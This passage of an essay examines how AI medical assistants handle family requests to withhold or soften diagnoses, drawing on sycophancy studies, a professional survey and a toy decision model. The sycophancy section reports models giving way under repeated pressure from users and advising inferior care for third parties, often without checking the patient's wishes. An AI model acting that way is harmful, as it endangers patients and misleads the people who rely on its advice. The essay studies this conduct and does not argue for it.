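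*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the son's case. It uses 450 cases, written from clinical guidance, in which a parent, a pet owner or an adult child asks an AI doctor or vet about somebody else's care. When the user kept asking for an inferior option, models gave inappropriate advice within five turns in 33% to 75% of the cases they had first answered well, depending on the model. When the user asked only neutral follow-up questions, the range was 4% to 41%. Under repeated requests, Claude Sonnet 5 gave way in 7% of the cases in its first reply, 42% by its second and 70% by its fifth.

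In 112 cases about older people, the team compared the effect of a patient requesting the inferior option with that of her adult child requesting it. The request increased inappropriate advice by 35 percentage points when it came from the patient and 33 when it came from the child, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A competent patient may choose less treatment for herself, so a model that respected individual autonomy should defer more to her than to her child. Fan's theory would give the family's wishes more weight, but the models rarely checked what the patient or the rest of the family thought. When the adult child requested the inferior option, the models asked about the patient's preferences, or suggested checking them, in only 13% of the replies where they first failed and 17.5% of the final replies where they did not fail.

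The size of the effect is uncertain. In the conversations they reviewed, two medical trainees found that the request increased inappropriate advice by 20 and 17 points, while the automated judge found an increase of 47. The inferior options were also limited to treatment and care, and none involved hiding a diagnosis.

Clinicians may get even more agreement from an AI assistant than relatives do. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), the odds of a sycophantic answer in multi-turn conversations were 2.6 times as high when the user was described as a physician rather than a layperson. If a doctor already sympathised with the son, the assistant might also give answers that favour him.

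None of these studies required a model to balance several ethical frameworks, so they don't show that pluralism causes paralysis. Sycophancy happens without pluralism, but a policy of adapting to the user's culture would make it harder to detect, because giving in to the son would look like respect for his family's customs.

### What professionals prefer

In September 2026, Bui and colleagues reported a survey of 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States. Of these, 170 worked in medicine, 121 in natural language processing (NLP, the field behind language models) and 57 in anthropology. The researchers told respondents that AI systems sometimes answer the same medical question differently in different languages, and asked which of two opinions they leaned towards.

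The first, which the researchers call consistency, was that the answer should rest only on current scientific knowledge, whatever the language. The second, adaptation, was that the answer should follow the medical practices of the culture the language belongs to, because language is part of cultural identity, which brings its own ideas of illness and healing.

They also put the question to 11 open language models, telling each to answer as a member of one of the professions in one of the countries.

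| Profession | People who chose consistency | Models' answers that chose consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53.7% | 83.6% |
| NLP | 61.2% | 80.0% |
| Anthropology | 19.2% | 16.2% |

These are averages across the three countries. Among medical respondents, 65% chose consistency in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. The German and American figures differed significantly, and only the German one differed significantly from an even split. In every country, at least 75% of the anthropologists chose adaptation.

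The models' answers matched the anthropologists' fairly well, but they greatly overstated support for consistency in the other two professions and did not reflect the differences between countries. The answers also depended on the language of the prompt. When it was not assigned a profession, one model, Aya Expanse, chose adaptation all 20 times in English and in German, and consistency all 20 times in Spanish. Developers who want to know what clinicians think will therefore have to ask them.

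The survey had only 53 to 60 medical respondents in each national group, and some were evidently still students, since they gave graduation years as late as 2030. Its wording also mixes scientific questions, such as how a drug works, with ethical questions that science can't settle, such as whether a son should hear his mother's diagnosis before she does. A respondent thinking of drugs could choose consistency and still want hospitals to adapt how they break bad news.

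The most common view among the 44 relevant written comments, expressed in 13 of them, was that medical content should stay the same while the way of communicating it may change. Under this view, telling the son's mother gradually would be acceptable, but telling her she has an ulcer would not, because that changes the content. Sending the son the result first is harder to classify, because the content stays the same but somebody else receives it.

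All three countries are Western, and opinion elsewhere may lean further towards adaptation. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes discussions among nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, participants supported AI agents tailored to their culture or region more than standardised ones, and liked agents that ask clarifying questions. The forum covered AI agents in general, so it doesn't show that people want their relatives to receive their test results.

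Bui and colleagues found no study that had tested whether consistency or adaptation gives users better outcomes. Supporters of consistency assume it is more accurate, and supporters of adaptation assume it is more useful. A hospital could compare the two by giving similar patients either a consistent AI or an adaptive one, then checking whether they understood their illness and whether the decision was made by the person they wanted to make it.

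### A small decision model

Without such a trial, we can at least work out what each policy assumes, using numbers invented for illustration. Suppose half of patients want to know their diagnosis. Telling a patient who doesn't want to know does 1 unit of harm, and withholding the diagnosis from a patient who wants it does 3 units. Asking a patient adds a burden of c units, which covers the staff's time and any distress the question causes. Suppose also that asking always reveals the patient's true wish, and that a family told first never passes the news on to the patient.

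The average cost per patient is then:

- always telling: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- always going through the family: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
- guessing, if the guess is right 80% of the time for both kinds of patient: 0.2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) = 0.4
- asking: c

Asking is the best policy when c is below 0.4. Above that, guessing is best, but only because the guesses are so accurate. At 75% accuracy, guessing would do no better than always telling, and nothing in CCBench suggests that models can infer a patient's preferences that well from past conversations.

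Different costs can reverse the order of the policies:

| Harm of telling a patient who didn't want to know | Harm of withholding from one who did | Always tell | Always go through the family | Guess (80% right) | Asking wins if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

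If withholding information from a patient who wants it is nine times as bad as telling a patient who doesn't, the best policy that doesn't involve asking patients is to tell everyone. If the reverse is true, the best policy is to go through the family. Doctors who agree on every medical fact could therefore choose opposite defaults because they disagree about which harm is worse.

The result also depends on the proportion of patients who want to know. If it were 87%, the share of European Americans in the Los Angeles survey who favoured telling, always telling would cause an expected harm of only 0.13 with the original harm values. With c at 0.2, the best policy under the model would be to ask Korean Americans, 47% of whom favoured telling, and to tell European Americans without asking. Many people would consider it unfair for a hospital to offer patients that choice based on their ethnicity,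 and the model does not account for unfairness.

It has no term for the family either. Suppose bypassing the family is a wrong in itself, worth 2 units each time. Always telling would then lose 2.5 units and going through the family 1.5, so going through the family would be better. Fan, who objects to asking the patient alone, would probably also say that c is large. A universalist would reply that c is a few minutes of a nurse's time. No survey of patients could settle that disagreement, because it is about what should count as a loss.

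*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that when a question doesn't specify how to weigh competing values, any single answer assumes a particular weighting, and asking for clarification can be more correct than answering. This is a good reason for an assistant to ask the mother what she wants, but a poor reason to keep asking the doctor for clarification while she waits for treatment.

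Another assumption of the model is that patients answer freely. If one answer in ten were wrong because a relative was listening, the expected loss from asking would be c + 0.2, and asking would be better than guessing only if c were below 0.2. Paying for a private room would then help make asking worthwhile.

### A few fixed rules, with the rest adaptable

Some people would refuse to weigh a lie against its benefits. One compromise accommodates them by setting a few rules that hold whatever the consequences and leaving everything else to local practice. The fixed rules might be that nobody lies to a patient who asks about her illness, and that emergency care never waits for a relative's permission. Families and hospitals could then decide who is told first, who is in the room and how much detail to give.

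The Behavioural Insights Team reports that some participants in a public deliberation wanted a similar approach for chatbots in general, in which international sources take priority on widely accepted matters such as human rights, and local perspectives are added. Brazilian participants stressed the local perspectives more. One proposal in *DeliberationBench* (2026) would have chatbots draw on local organisations' perspectives unless these conflict with fundamental human rights or marginalise some groups.

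The exact wording of the rules matters. A ban on lying to a patient who asks would not stop the ulcer note, because the mother hasn't asked anything. To stop it, the rule would have to forbid false statements to any patient, whether or not she asks. The emergency rule also has a gap, since a doctor could have cited a duty of emergency care to insert a breathing tube in Zhao and colleagues' 97-year-old patient, who had said he didn't want one. Adding "unless the patient has refused" closes that gap, but it also settles a dispute between the patient and his family in the patient's favour.

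Defenders of family authority can therefore object that the fixed rules already favor one side. A ban on false statements, for example, rules out the protective lies that *Truth telling in medicine* defends. An exception for human rights also favors one side, though less openly, because someone has to decide whether making one's own medical decisions is a human right. The objection is correct, but having no fixed rule favors a side too, because it leaves the patient with whoever has the most power over her. The ban is a fairly small burden for most families but a heavy one for those who believe that only a lie will protect their mother.

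Universalists have the opposite complaint, that the adaptable part leaves the weak unprotected. A hospital could obey both rules and still keep a woman ignorant of her condition for months. Her relatives would hear every result and answer every question, and the hospital would avoid lying to her by not talking to her at all. The evidence on sycophancy strengthens this complaint, since the adaptable part gives an assistant the most room to give in to whoever is typing.

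The fixed rules need protection from the same pressure. Mishra and colleagues instructed the models to put the patient's care first, then tested them on the cases about children, in which parents asked for the inferior option in various styles. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of switching to inappropriate advice fell from 57% to 42%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 40% to 32%. The instruction helped, but both models still switched too often for the rule to count as fixed. A hospital could add a separate check that compares each draft with the pathology report and blocks any message that contradicts it.

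The compromise could add a third rule that somebody must ask the patient in private, before serious news goes to anyone else, how much she wants to know and who should decide. This would answer much of the universalists' complaint. But the compromise would then be very close to letting each patient choose who decides, and Fan would reject it for the same reason. Without the third rule, the son can't have his ulcer note, but he can still keep his mother from learning that there is a result.
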